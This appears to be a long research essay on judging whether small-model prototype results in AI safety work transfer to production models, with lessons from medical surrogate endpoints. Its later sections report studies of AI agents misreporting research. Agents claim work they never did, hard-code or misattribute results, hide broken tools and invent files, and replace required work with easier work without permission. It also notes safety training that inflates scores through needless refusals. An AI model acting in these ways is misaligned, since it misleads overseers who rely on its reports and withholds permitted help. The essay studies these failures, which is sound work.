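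The winning methods may also have made the model worse at following instructions. They lowered scores on an instruction-following test for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but this test had only 200 questions, so their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

### What the 65% and 72% figures measure

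Chen and colleagues also ran a search on a production-scale model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve a version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic reported that this solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

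Both percentages measure progress from the early version toward a perfect score on a Petri audit that covers ten kinds of behaviour. The 65% is therefore not a share of the distance between the early version and the released one, and it doesn't mean that 65% of harmful responses disappeared. If a model improves on k of the ten behaviours and closes shares c₁ to c_k of their gaps, its score is

(k/10) × (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_k)^(1/k)

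A model that closes half the gap on eight behaviours and improves none of the others would score 0.8 × 50% = 40%.

Sonnet 5 ran its experiments directly on the early Opus 4.8, so this trial didn't test transfer from a prototype. The same audit was used to choose the winner and to produce the 65%, so luck in the selection may have raised that figure. The trial shows that an automated search can improve a production-scale model when the agent can experiment on it directly, but not that the solutions found on small models would work there. The audit is only a stand-in for real use, and the researchers didn't check whether the improvement would last after further reinforcement learning.

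An audit score can also rise for the wrong reason. In a similar search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48% partly by making the model refuse harmless requests more often. The best method that stayed within the limit the researchers had set on such refusals scored 22%. In the Opus 4.8 trial, they applied similar checks and also rejected solutions that made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested.

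### Why the August methods may have transferred better

| | April 2026 | August 2026, small-model searches |
|---|---|---|
| What guided the search | One chat-preference task | Three to five benchmarks per failure |
| Models in the search | 0.5 and 4 billion parameters | About 2 to 7 billion parameters |
| Larger models tested | Claude Sonnet 4 | Open models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger |
| Methods tested on a larger model | One | One for each of ten failures |
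| Result on the larger model | Gain of 0.5 points, within noise | Gains on the secret benchmarks held |

Using several benchmarks has the best direct support. Chen and colleagues repeated the prompt-injection search with a single benchmark. The winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but of two others that the agents hadn't used, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed only 2.0% on the other. They also ran three single-benchmark searches on disguised harmful requests, and each winner's average change on the other benchmarks was close to zero.

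The formula for the expected gain also shows that adding benchmarks can help more than adding runs. Averaging a method's gains over m benchmarks with unrelated quirks divides both σp² and σn² by m. With three benchmarks and equal variances, the expected target gain is 1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/3), or three fifths of the measured gain. With unlimited runs on one benchmark, it would be only half. Real benchmarks for the same failure probably share some quirks, so the advantage would be smaller. Using more benchmarks also doesn't reduce the effect of quirks in the small model itself.

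The change from the prototype to the larger model was also smaller for the August methods. The larger model was still fairly small, at 4.7 times the size of a small open model, and the researchers tested it on the same kinds of failure. The April method had to work with a different family of models, new preference data and Anthropic's production training system all at once.

The standard of success may also have been easier to meet in August. The researchers had chosen small models with plenty of room to improve, and a method succeeded if it made a model safer than it was without extra training. The April reports don't show how much room for improvement Sonnet 4 had.

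Neither study varied these differences one at a time, except for the number of benchmarks, so the separate effects of the others are unknown. Testing Sonnet 4 with the April method that scored 0.97 would show whether the choice of method mattered. To test whether the August methods transfer to a production model, researchers could apply the ones that did best on the small models to the early Opus 4.8 without further search.

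## Telling an indicative result from an established one

A prototype result is indicative if it gives reason to test a claim on the target system. It is established once someone has confirmed it there, and it can also count as established if it comes from a stand-in that researchers have already shown to predict the target for that kind of question. One experiment can support both kinds of claim. Chen and colleagues established that their methods work on somewhat larger open models, but their evidence that they would also work on a production model is only indicative.

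### Seven checks on a prototype result

Suppose a team wants to stop its production coding agent from reporting that tests passed when it never ran them. The team trains a 4-billion-parameter model with a new method, gives the model tasks with simulated tools, and uses a language model to check its reports. False reports fall from 20% of tasks to 14%. The team can work through seven checks, leaving the most expensive until last.

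1. List every part of the target system that the experiment replaced. Here the team replaced the model, the tools and the engineers who would read the reports. The list should also include easier tasks, shorter training and any settings the team changed to save money. A bad sign is a part that nobody can account for, such as a judge's instructions copied from an earlier project, because nobody will have checked its effect.

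2. Ask whether the difficulty lies in a part the team replaced. Perhaps the production agent makes false reports mainly when a tool hangs late in a long task. If the simulated tools always reply at once, the experiment has removed the situation that causes the problem. It is a bad sign if the prototype is easier than the real system in the respect that makes the problem hard. Running the tests on a copy of the code would matter much less.

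3. Compare the gain with the noise floor. With 200 different tasks for each version, the standard error of the difference is √(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.14 × 0.86/200), or 3.7 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap of 6 points or more, in one direction or the other, about 11% of the time. With 1,000 tasks each, the standard error would be 1.7 points. But more tasks don't show how much results vary between training runs, so a single run of each version is a bad sign however many tasks it covers. A gain is also suspect if the team picked it as the best of many.

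4. Look at the trend over at least three sizes or levels of realism. Any two results lie on a straight line, so it takes a third to show whether a trend is steady. The team could test the model with fixed tool replies, then with a working mock, then on copies of real projects. If the method removes 40%, 30% and then 15% of false reports, there is little reason to expect much benefit in real use. A gain that shrinks with model size may only reflect poor tuning.

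5. Change the stand-in and see whether the result survives. The team can try another model family, another judge or another set of tools, one at a time so that it can tell which change mattered. It is a bad sign if the gain disappears when a second judge reads the same reports, because the gain probably depended on a quirk of the first judge.

6. Find the stand-in's past record on similar questions. This means finding earlier methods that someone tried on both the stand-in and the target, and counting how often the two results agreed. A record that contains only successes is a bad sign, and so is one from a different kind of question. A small model that ranks datasets well may be poor at ranking safety training. A short record also proves little, since coin tosses would get at least four out of five calls right 19% of the time.

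7. Run one decisive test on the target. Beforehand, the team should write down the outcome it will measure, the smallest gain worth having and the result that would make it drop the claim. If the production agent makes false reports in 5% of tasks and the team wants to detect a fall to 3%, it needs about 1,500 tasks per version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A test with 100 tasks would probably find nothing whether or not the method works. Another bad sign is a team that explains away every failure, because then no result could count against the claim.

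Only the test on the target can establish a result directly, though a long and relevant record can do so indirectly. The other checks can expose a weak result, but a result that passes them all is still indicative.

### Why a good stand-in can still mislead

Suppose one new method in ten helps the target, and the stand-in gives the right answer 80% of the time whether or not a method helps. If a team tries 100 methods, 8 of the 10 that help will look good on the stand-in, and so will 18 of the 90 that don't. Only 8 of those 26 positive results, or 31%, are correct.

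The calculation is simpler in odds. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, apply the same rule to the successive stages of drug development:

odds after the test = odds before the test × TPR/FPR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of helpful methods that pass the test, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unhelpful methods that pass. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, passing raises the odds that a method is helpful from 1/9 to 1/9 × 0.8/0.2 = 4/9, so 4 helpful methods pass for every 9 unhelpful ones.

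How likely a positive result is to be correct depends heavily on how likely an improvement was beforehand. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 4% to 39% of the later rewrites were improvements. At those two rates, a positive result from the same stand-in would be correct 14% and 72% of the time, respectively. When a developer chooses between two datasets, one is nearly always better, so a stand-in with a decision accuracy of 80% leads to the right choice 80% of the time. The same accuracy is much less reassuring when the developer is testing whether an unlikely idea works at all.

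The stand-in is still worth using because it lets the team find 8 of the 10 helpful methods with 26 expensive tests on the target, whereas finding all 10 without it would take 100.

### When a second stand-in helps

The team could next try the 26 promising methods on a second stand-in that is equally accurate but whose errors are unrelated to the first's. On average, 6.4 of the 8 helpful methods would pass, as would 3.6 of the 18 unhelpful ones. A method that passed both tests would have a 64% chance of being helpful. Passing on a third independent stand-in would raise this to 88%.

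The two stand-ins are independent if an unhelpful method that passes the first one's test is no more likely than other unhelpful methods to pass the second's. Two judges that both overrate confident writing aren't independent, because a method that only makes the agent sound more confident can pass both tests. If the second stand-in always gives the same answer as the first, all 26 methods pass again, and the share of them that are helpful stays at 31%. If a shared flaw forces the same answer for half of the methods and the other answers are independent, on average 7.2 helpful and 10.8 unhelpful methods pass both tests, and the helpful share rises to 40%.

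Language models from different companies share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which may explain part of the overlap, but the mistakes are not independent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using two of the best available models as judges may therefore provide less independent evidence than it seems to.

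Agreement between model judges is weak evidence that they are right, because even judges that work differently can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. On criteria rated on a scale, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human ratings.

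One accurate stand-in can be more useful than several mediocre ones. Scannell and Bosley simulated drug screening with one good candidate in ten, and varied how closely the screens' scores tracked the real outcome and each other. A single screen with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for every good one it found. Two screens with correlations of 0.7 needed 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 needed 70. The single screen also produced a higher share of correct positives. Adding a second screen can lower that share if its scores closely track the first screen's but only weakly track the real outcome.

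In much of the simulated range, raising a screen's correlation with the real outcome by 0.1 increased the share of correct positives more than testing ten times as many candidates did. The simulation assumes that scores follow bell curves, so the exact trade-off may not apply to AI experiments. But the result is a reason to put more effort into the quality of the stand-in and less into a longer search.

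### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have long used surrogate endpoints, measurements that replace the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 based on a surrogate endpoint, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*.

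The best-known failure concerns heart rhythm. After a heart attack, people with more than ten premature heartbeats an hour are at greater risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress these beats, so doctors had reason to hope that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did. Investigators first gave patients one of three drugs, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose premature beats had decreased to continue with the drug or take a placebo. The surrogate had therefore improved in every patient compared. After an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a matching placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

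Premature beats identified patients at risk, but suppressing the beats with these drugs didn't remove the risk. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) uses CAST to show that correlation with the outcome across patients is necessary but not sufficient for a surrogate. Treatments can also affect the outcome in ways that the surrogate doesn't measure. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* notes that proposed surrogates usually predict how individual patients will do, but less often predict a treatment's effect.

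A benchmark score may correlate closely with usefulness across existing models, yet a particular training method can raise the score without making the model more useful. The track record of a stand-in such as a benchmark should therefore compare past gains on the stand-in with gains on the target, since comparing scores across models doesn't show whether improving one improves the other.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out what a surrogate would have to do. A test for whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. Let T be the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. In simplified form, the two main criteria are

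P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

The first criterion means that once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome any better, so the treatment's whole effect must show up in the surrogate. The second criterion means that the surrogate carries some information about the outcome. Prentice also excludes cases in which a treatment changes the surrogate but the effects of those changes on average risk exactly cancel out. In CAST, the count of premature beats failed the first criterion, because the drugs raised the death rate by some route that the count didn't capture.

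For the coding agent, S is the fall in false reports on the prototype and T is the fall in production. Two methods could each lower the prototype's rate by 6 points, one by teaching the agent to run the tests and the other by teaching it to write reports so vague that the judge finds nothing false in them. We could predict T much better if we knew which method the team used, so the prototype's score fails the first criterion.

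The first criterion is hard to verify. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* describes a common check, in which the treatment's effect on the outcome must become statistically insignificant after researchers adjust for the surrogate. A small trial can meet that condition simply because it has too little data.

Prentice also notes that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when blood-pressure drugs are compared, but probably not when cholesterol drugs are. The FDA calls a surrogate validated when a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence, usually from several randomised trials, show that an effect on the surrogate predicts a clinical benefit. A developer can then win approval without a further study of the outcome itself. A surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit when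 the rationale is strong but the clinical data are still insufficient. It can support only accelerated approval, which is meant for serious diseases and requires later studies to confirm the benefit. A result on a validated surrogate is comparable to an established result, and a result on a reasonably likely surrogate is comparable to an indicative one.

Even a validated surrogate has a limited range of use. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* warns developers not to assume that a surrogate accepted for one drug will be acceptable in a different clinical setting. For example, the FDA accepts bone density as evidence that an osteoporosis drug works in men, but only after the drug has been shown to reduce spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. An AI team could similarly test a method once on the real outcome, then rely on a surrogate when applying the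 method to closely related models.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A trial with a surrogate endpoint tests the real drug on real patients and replaces only the outcome. An AI prototype often replaces the model and its environment as well, so it is more like testing a drug on mice.

Evidence about surrogates also stays valid longer in medicine than in AI. Human bodies change very little between trials, so decades of trials can show how blood pressure relates to strokes. AI developers release new models every few months, and a surrogate that predicted the last generation well may not predict the next. Unlike a patient's heart, a model can also recognise a test and behave differently.

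In other respects, AI researchers have an easier task. Doctors may have to wait years to count deaths or strokes, while an AI team with access to the target can often measure the real outcome in days. The team can also run identical copies of a model under different conditions. Developers could therefore build records for their stand-ins much faster than medical researchers can, provided they keep results from methods that failed.

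### Real improvements that a prototype hides

In the example with 100 methods, the team rejects 74 based on the stand-in, including 2 that would have helped. Each rejection has a 97% chance of being correct, but the team still loses a fifth of the 10 real improvements. If the team requires a method to pass two independent stand-ins, it loses 3.6 of the 10 on average.

The losses are much worse when the prototype is too small to do the task at all, because helpful and unhelpful methods then look equally useless. The true positive rate equals the false positive rate, so the result doesn't change the odds that the method helps. A method that had a 10% chance of helping before the test still has a 10% chance after failing it.

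A prototype can also be too crude to show a gain. For example, if simulated customers explain everything clearly, an agent that has become better at recovering from misunderstandings will seem no better than before.

A team can check for this problem with a positive control, which means trying a change on the prototype that is already known to help the target. If the prototype shows no gain from that change, then seeing no gain from a new method is little evidence that the method won't help the target. The control's effect should be about as large as the gain the team hopes to find, because a prototype that shows a huge effect may still miss a modest one.

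Wrongly rejected methods are hard to notice because teams rarely test them again. Trying a few rejected methods on the real model would give a fairer record of the prototype's accuracy, but it is an inefficient way to recover lost improvements. If the team tested 10 of the 74 rejected methods at random, it would have only a 25% chance of finding at least one of the two that help. Retesting near misses and methods that need an ability the prototype lacks would be a better way to find them.

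People can also stretch a negative result too far. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 article, argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's findings from people who had recently had heart attacks to people with many other heart conditions. The trial's preliminary report had described its relevance to other patients as unknown. CAST didn't test flecainide on those patients, but that doesn't mean the drug is safe for them. Similarly, a method that fails on one production model may still work on another, or with different settings.

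### When indicative evidence is enough to act on

Whether to act depends on the cost of each mistake as well as on the probability p that the method works. Let B be the benefit of adopting a method that works and C the loss from adopting one that doesn't. On average, adopting it is better than doing nothing if

pB > (1 − p)C

With p at 31%, the benefit has to be more than 2.25 times the loss.

The team can also pay for a test on the target before deciding. Suppose B is $1 million, C is $600,000 and a fully reliable test costs $100,000. Adopting the method immediately would lose about $108,000 on average, while testing first and adopting the method only if it passes would gain about $208,000. If the team could easily undo the change, C might be only $50,000. Adopting immediately would then gain about $273,000, so the test wouldn't be worth its cost. If C were $600,000 but the test cost $400,000,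 the team would do best to drop the method or look for better cheap evidence.

In safety decisions, one of the two mistakes is often much more harmful than the other. If a small-model experiment suggests that a monitor misses one kind of deception, a developer can add a second monitor at modest cost, even if the finding probably won't transfer. Equally strong evidence that a new training method prevents deception wouldn't justify switching off the existing monitor, because serious misbehaviour could go undetected if the result didn't transfer.

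Accelerated drug approval shows both the value and the risk of acting early. Some people with serious diseases can't wait for full evidence and are willing to risk taking a drug that might not work. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024) reports on a study of 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, 22% had left the market, and 15% were still in trials. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, so at least a fifth became regular approvals without a demonstrated clinical benefit.

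An AI team that adopts a method on indicative evidence runs a similar risk of keeping it by default. The team can reduce that risk by setting a date to test the method on the target model, deciding in advance what result would lead them to remove it, and keeping the old version ready until then.

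## How often results are overstated, and in what ways

Overclaiming means stating a conclusion more broadly or more firmly than the experiment supports. In one example, a team's new method cut a small coding agent's false test reports from 20% of simulated tasks to 14%. The team could overstate this work in five ways when writing it up.

| Form of overclaiming | What the team did | What it writes |
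|---|---|---|
| Dropping the stand-in from the claim | Tested a small model with simulated tools | "The method reduces false reports by coding agents." |
| Turning "can" into "does" | Trained a model on purpose to hide failed tests | "Coding agents hide failed tests." |
| Giving the best run as typical | Ran five seeds, with falls of 1 to 6 points | "The method lowers false reports by 6 points." |
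| Presenting a simulated step as a performed one | Had a language model guess how engineers would rate the reports | "Engineers found the reports more trustworthy." |
| Attaching a number to the wrong experiment | Measured 14% with simulated tools | "With live tools, the rate was 14%." |

A reader could catch the invented ratings and the misplaced 14% by comparing the paper with the team's files. The overly broad claims about coding agents are harder to catch this way because the numbers behind them are correct.

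### Overclaiming by human authors

Lipton and Steinhardt warned in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that papers often presented speculation as explanation and failed to identify which change had produced a gain. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (2024), Leech and colleagues listed more than 40 practices that fall short of fraud but can undermine a result, though the list does not show how often they occur. One is reporting the luckiest random seed. Another is tuning a new method more carefully than its baseline, which has inflated many reported optimizer speedups.

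The largest count of overgeneralized claims is in *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), which examined 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. After a statistical correction, it estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. In the uncorrected data, the odds of such a claim rose by about 23% a year.

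These papers draw conclusions about AI in general from the model they tested, which is often a weak one. The median paper's model trailed the best one available at the time of testing by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether the reasoning mode was on. Generalizing from the tested model can therefore make AI look less capable than it is. In an invented example from the audit, researchers test GPT-4o mini without tools or reasoning and conclude that language models fail at clinical diagnosis.

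Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim that any particular abstract is wrong, since a stronger model might have failed too. They had a language model classify the abstracts and compared its labels with those of other models on 150 papers, because they couldn't afford human coders for the whole collection.

Other evidence is less direct. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims to have the best result so far, found "state of the art" or a variant in 20% to over 50% of accepted abstracts, depending on the AI conference. Strong claims are therefore common, but some are surely justified. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly journal articles stated their main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, ratings tended to be higher for the abstract and conclusion than for the discussion.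 *RIGOURATE* (2026), which studies machine-learning papers, describes overstated claims as rarely false but often stronger than the evidence. Its case study traced many of them to missing details and loose phrasing.

### An integrity check on 135 papers by AI agents

AI agents can now run experiments and write complete papers, and they leave code and logs that others can check. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write a follow-up to each of 15 scientific papers, in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. An author of each original paper proposed the follow-up's direction and set the conditions for success. The agents had no time limit, and their instructions required every number to trace to a log entry.

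GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 submissions four times, using a list of integrity questions written for its task. Only 21 passed, 11 of them by GPT-6 Astra, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5. None from the other six agents passed. Many submissions had problems, and some had more than one. In 90, the paper didn't match its code. In 85, it reported numbers that contradicted the records, and in 68 it claimed work the agent hadn't done.

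A submission had to pass every question, of which there were about 18 on average. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each one independently would pass all 18 only 40% of the time. This strict standard explains only part of the result, though. If passing 90% of the questions were enough, the number of successful submissions would rise from 21 to 31, and the same six agents would still have none.

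Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to see how the failures arose. In 58 of them, the agent accepted its own checks too readily. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent built its completion check from the program's list rather than the original plan, so the check reported that all 41 scheduled runs were finished although four planned runs were missing. In 21 of the 64 runs, the agent, without permission, replaced required work with something easier, such as fewer experiments or a simpler comparison.

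### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

An agent can fail an integrity check by inventing a result or by misreporting a real one. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the judge's verdicts question by question to distinguish the two. Submissions failed 52% of the questions about whether the paper matched the code, but only 1% of those about hard-coded values, which are results typed into a program instead of computed. One paper claimed 400 passes over the training data when the logs showed 320.

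The researchers then traced individual numbers by hand. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions and set aside 45 that weren't results. Of the other 211, 158 came from the experiment the paper described. Another 47 existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 appeared nowhere in the files.

| What the paper reports | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
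| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The baseline method's run |
| An error averaged over three seeds | A single seed |
| An error of 0.144 for the control | A different version of the model |
| A multiplier of 1.57 for computing overhead | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

Misplaced numbers therefore made up 47 of the 53 unsupported ones, or 89%. The sample contained too many numbers that an automatic checker had already confirmed, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. The 6 missing numbers may not have been invented either, since an agent may have calculated them without saving them.

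Searching the result files for a reported number is a poor test, because it would accept 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers. The files contain so many numbers that 88% of deliberately wrong values also matched something. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. Of the 85 numbers it confirmed, 78 were correctly attributed. But it confirmed only about half of the correctly attributed numbers in the sample, so a number it can't confirm isn't necessarily wrong.

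Misattribution can be accidental, or it can be a way of choosing a better result. Counting how often the errors favour the agent's own method would help distinguish the two. InnovationEval, a 2026 study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite, provides clearer evidence of selection. Its agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed the effect of improper selection.

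People misattribute results too, as in the news report on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 test.

A paper can report correct numbers and still overstate its results. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), people checked five papers written by AI agents and found that the numbers were almost always correct. The remaining errors were claims about a wider class of methods or settings than the agents had tested. A team of agents that checked one another's work made as many errors per paper as a single agent, while producing about 90 times as much text. Five papers are too few to compare the two systems, but the errors resemble the overgeneralizations in human authors' abstracts.

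### Simulated work reported as done

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues looked for a more serious problem, where a paper describes an experiment that its code doesn't perform. Their tool, FabScore, uses a coding agent to extract each numerical result and figure label from a paper, inspect the code and run it if necessary. They call any mismatch a fabrication, even if a programming error caused it, so the term doesn't imply intent.

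The FabScore evaluation covered 144 papers written mainly or entirely by AI. Three automated research systems (AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS) produced 30 papers each. The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author.

| Source | Claims verified | Claims impossible to verify | Claims fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
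| FARS | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| AI Scientist | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |

The rate for accepted conference papers could be far too low, because more than two-thirds of their claims were impossible to verify.

Across all sources, 21.2% of claims were fabricated by this definition. In about 40% of those cases, simulated, invented or hard-coded values replaced real data or part of an experiment. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, supposedly the share of trials that reached a goal, but its code had added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85.

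Hard-coded results were much rarer in *Into the Unknown*, where the judge found them in 2 of 135 submissions. That benchmark used newer models and gave them rules of conduct in advance, either of which could explain the difference. The two studies also used different judges and definitions.

Agents may substitute a simulation because they can't do the real work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 language models 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as a broken file reader or a missing download tool. They define upward deception by the condition

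Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

where g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report and τ (tau, here not a treatment effect) is the full record of what it did. Φ (phi) is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The condition therefore holds when the report describes a success but the record shows a failure.

When the file reader was broken, the models gave an answer without disclosing the problem in 62.5% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the user asked for a file that didn't exist online, the models created a fake one and passed it off as real in 45% of cases on average. GPT-5's rate was zero because, although it often created a file, it labelled the contents as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues count as honest.

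Telling three of the models not to guess and to report any problem reduced undisclosed failures from 64–83% to 25–50%. Dropping the requirement to answer in a fixed format also helped.

These rates apply only when something has gone wrong, and the tasks involved reading and downloading files, not running experiments. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. But a research agent meets similar obstacles whenever a dataset is missing or a program fails.

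### Agents that withdrew their claims

Other evidence suggests that agents don't always exaggerate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed Claude's papers and rejected both.

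The researchers read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up for negative results. One dropped its planned headline finding after an early test showed no effect. In the other project, a repeat of the experiment seemed to overturn the negative result, but the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five. In a survey the researchers ran beforehand, 7 of 11 colleagues expected the agents to cherry-pick or otherwise manipulate their results.

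The agents still overstated negative results, claiming that something was impossible after a few failed attempts. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model that might show when its input data had changed. None worked, and the agent concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap".

Claude Opus 4.8 also took part in *Into the Unknown*, where all 15 of its submissions failed the integrity check. The two findings are compatible because Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any serious mismatch with the records, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made a conclusion more appealing. Two projects are also too few to show how often agents behave this well.

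### Which rates depend on the judge

The result of 21 passes in 135 comes from one judge, GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same questions and grading rules. It passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The judges disagreed on 8 submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient on 7 of them. Nobody has checked which judge is closer to a careful human auditor. Claude Opus 5.5's 40% pass rate also can't be applied to all the submissions, because the researchers deliberately included some that had already passed.

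Each judge may favour models from its own company. GPT-6 Astra gave its own submissions the most passes, and Claude Opus 5.5's extra leniency was greatest for Anthropic's agents. With only 30 submissions, the second pattern could be due to chance.

FabScore's rate also depends on the judge. On the same 30 papers, it flagged 144 fabrications with Claude Code as the judge, of which human experts confirmed 142, and 337 with Codex, of which they confirmed 270. The researchers used Claude Code for the full study because it produced fewer false positives, but it evidently missed many real problems. The overall rate of 21.2% is therefore more likely too low than too high.

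| Finding | Who judged | Evidence from other judges |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% of abstracts generalize to "AI" | A language model | Other language models labelled 150 papers for comparison |
| 21 of 135 submissions pass | GPT-6 Astra | A second judge passed twice as many in a sample of 30 |
| 21.2% of claims fabricated | Claude Code | Codex found nearly twice as many confirmed cases in 30 papers |
| 62.5% of broken-reader failures undisclosed | GPT-5, also one of the models tested | No comparison with a second judge |
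| 81% of unsupported numbers misattributed | Two of the researchers | They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled |

The last figure doesn't depend on a model's verdict, but it comes from only 53 unsupported numbers in one benchmark.

AI reviewers may also score a paper higher when they see only the manuscript. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 117 papers from three agents. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, between its averages for rejected and accepted human papers at a major conference. Other AI reviewers, which could also inspect the code and logs, scored the same papers 0.85 points lower. Because the reviewers differed too, the extra evidence may not explain the whole drop.

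Two of the researchers also compared each paper with the files. They found mismatches in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. But 41% of Codex's papers relied on too little evidence, such as a single small dataset.

A judge is a stand-in for a careful human audit, and its ranking of agents seems to transfer better than its pass rate. In the sample of 30, both judges found the fewest integrity failures in submissions from OpenAI's models, then Anthropic's, then the open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues found the same order in their human inspection, which covered different papers and older models.

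## Reporting a prototype result honestly

Suppose a team has a new way to train a shop's customer-service agent to make fewer mistakes with orders. It tests the method on a 1-billion-parameter model, with a language model playing the customers and a mocked order database. The agent gets 28% of orders wrong, compared with 40% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the method cuts errors by 30%. The company wants to use it on its much larger production model. A good report would show exactly what the 30% measures and what is still unknown about the real shop.

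### What to include

The team can start with a table that marks each part of the target system as real, reduced, simulated or absent. "Reduced" means the experiment used a smaller or shorter version of the part, and "absent" means it used nothing in that part's place.

| Part | In the real shop | In the experiment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop policy | Written rules | The same rules | Real |
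| Model | Production model | 1 billion parameters | Reduced |
| Customers | People | A language model | Simulated |
| Order database | Live and sometimes slow | A mock that always replies at once | Simulated |
| Staff who take over difficult cases | Available | None | Absent |

This table keeps readers from mistaking a simulated step for one the team carried out. Parts missing from the prototype are the easiest to forget, because nothing in the experiment's files refers to them. In the real shop, staff may already catch some of the mistakes the method prevents, so it could help less there.

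The title and abstract should be no broader than the experiment. "Fewer order errors in customer-service agents" covers every such agent, but adding "in a simulated shop" limits it to the setting tested. Some technical terms also imply that a result transfers. König and colleagues point out that researchers who announce a "scaling law" are usually claiming that their small-scale results hold at larger scales.

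The report should give the number of attempts and explain how the team chose the one it reports. Suppose the team tried 12 versions of the method, and the best one reduced errors by 40%. The team then trained that version five more times and tested it on new tasks, where errors fell by 30% on average. Reporting only the 40% would present a lucky run as typical. The report should also give the number of settings tried for the new method and for ordinary fine-tuning, because a poorly tuned baseline can by itself make the new method look better.

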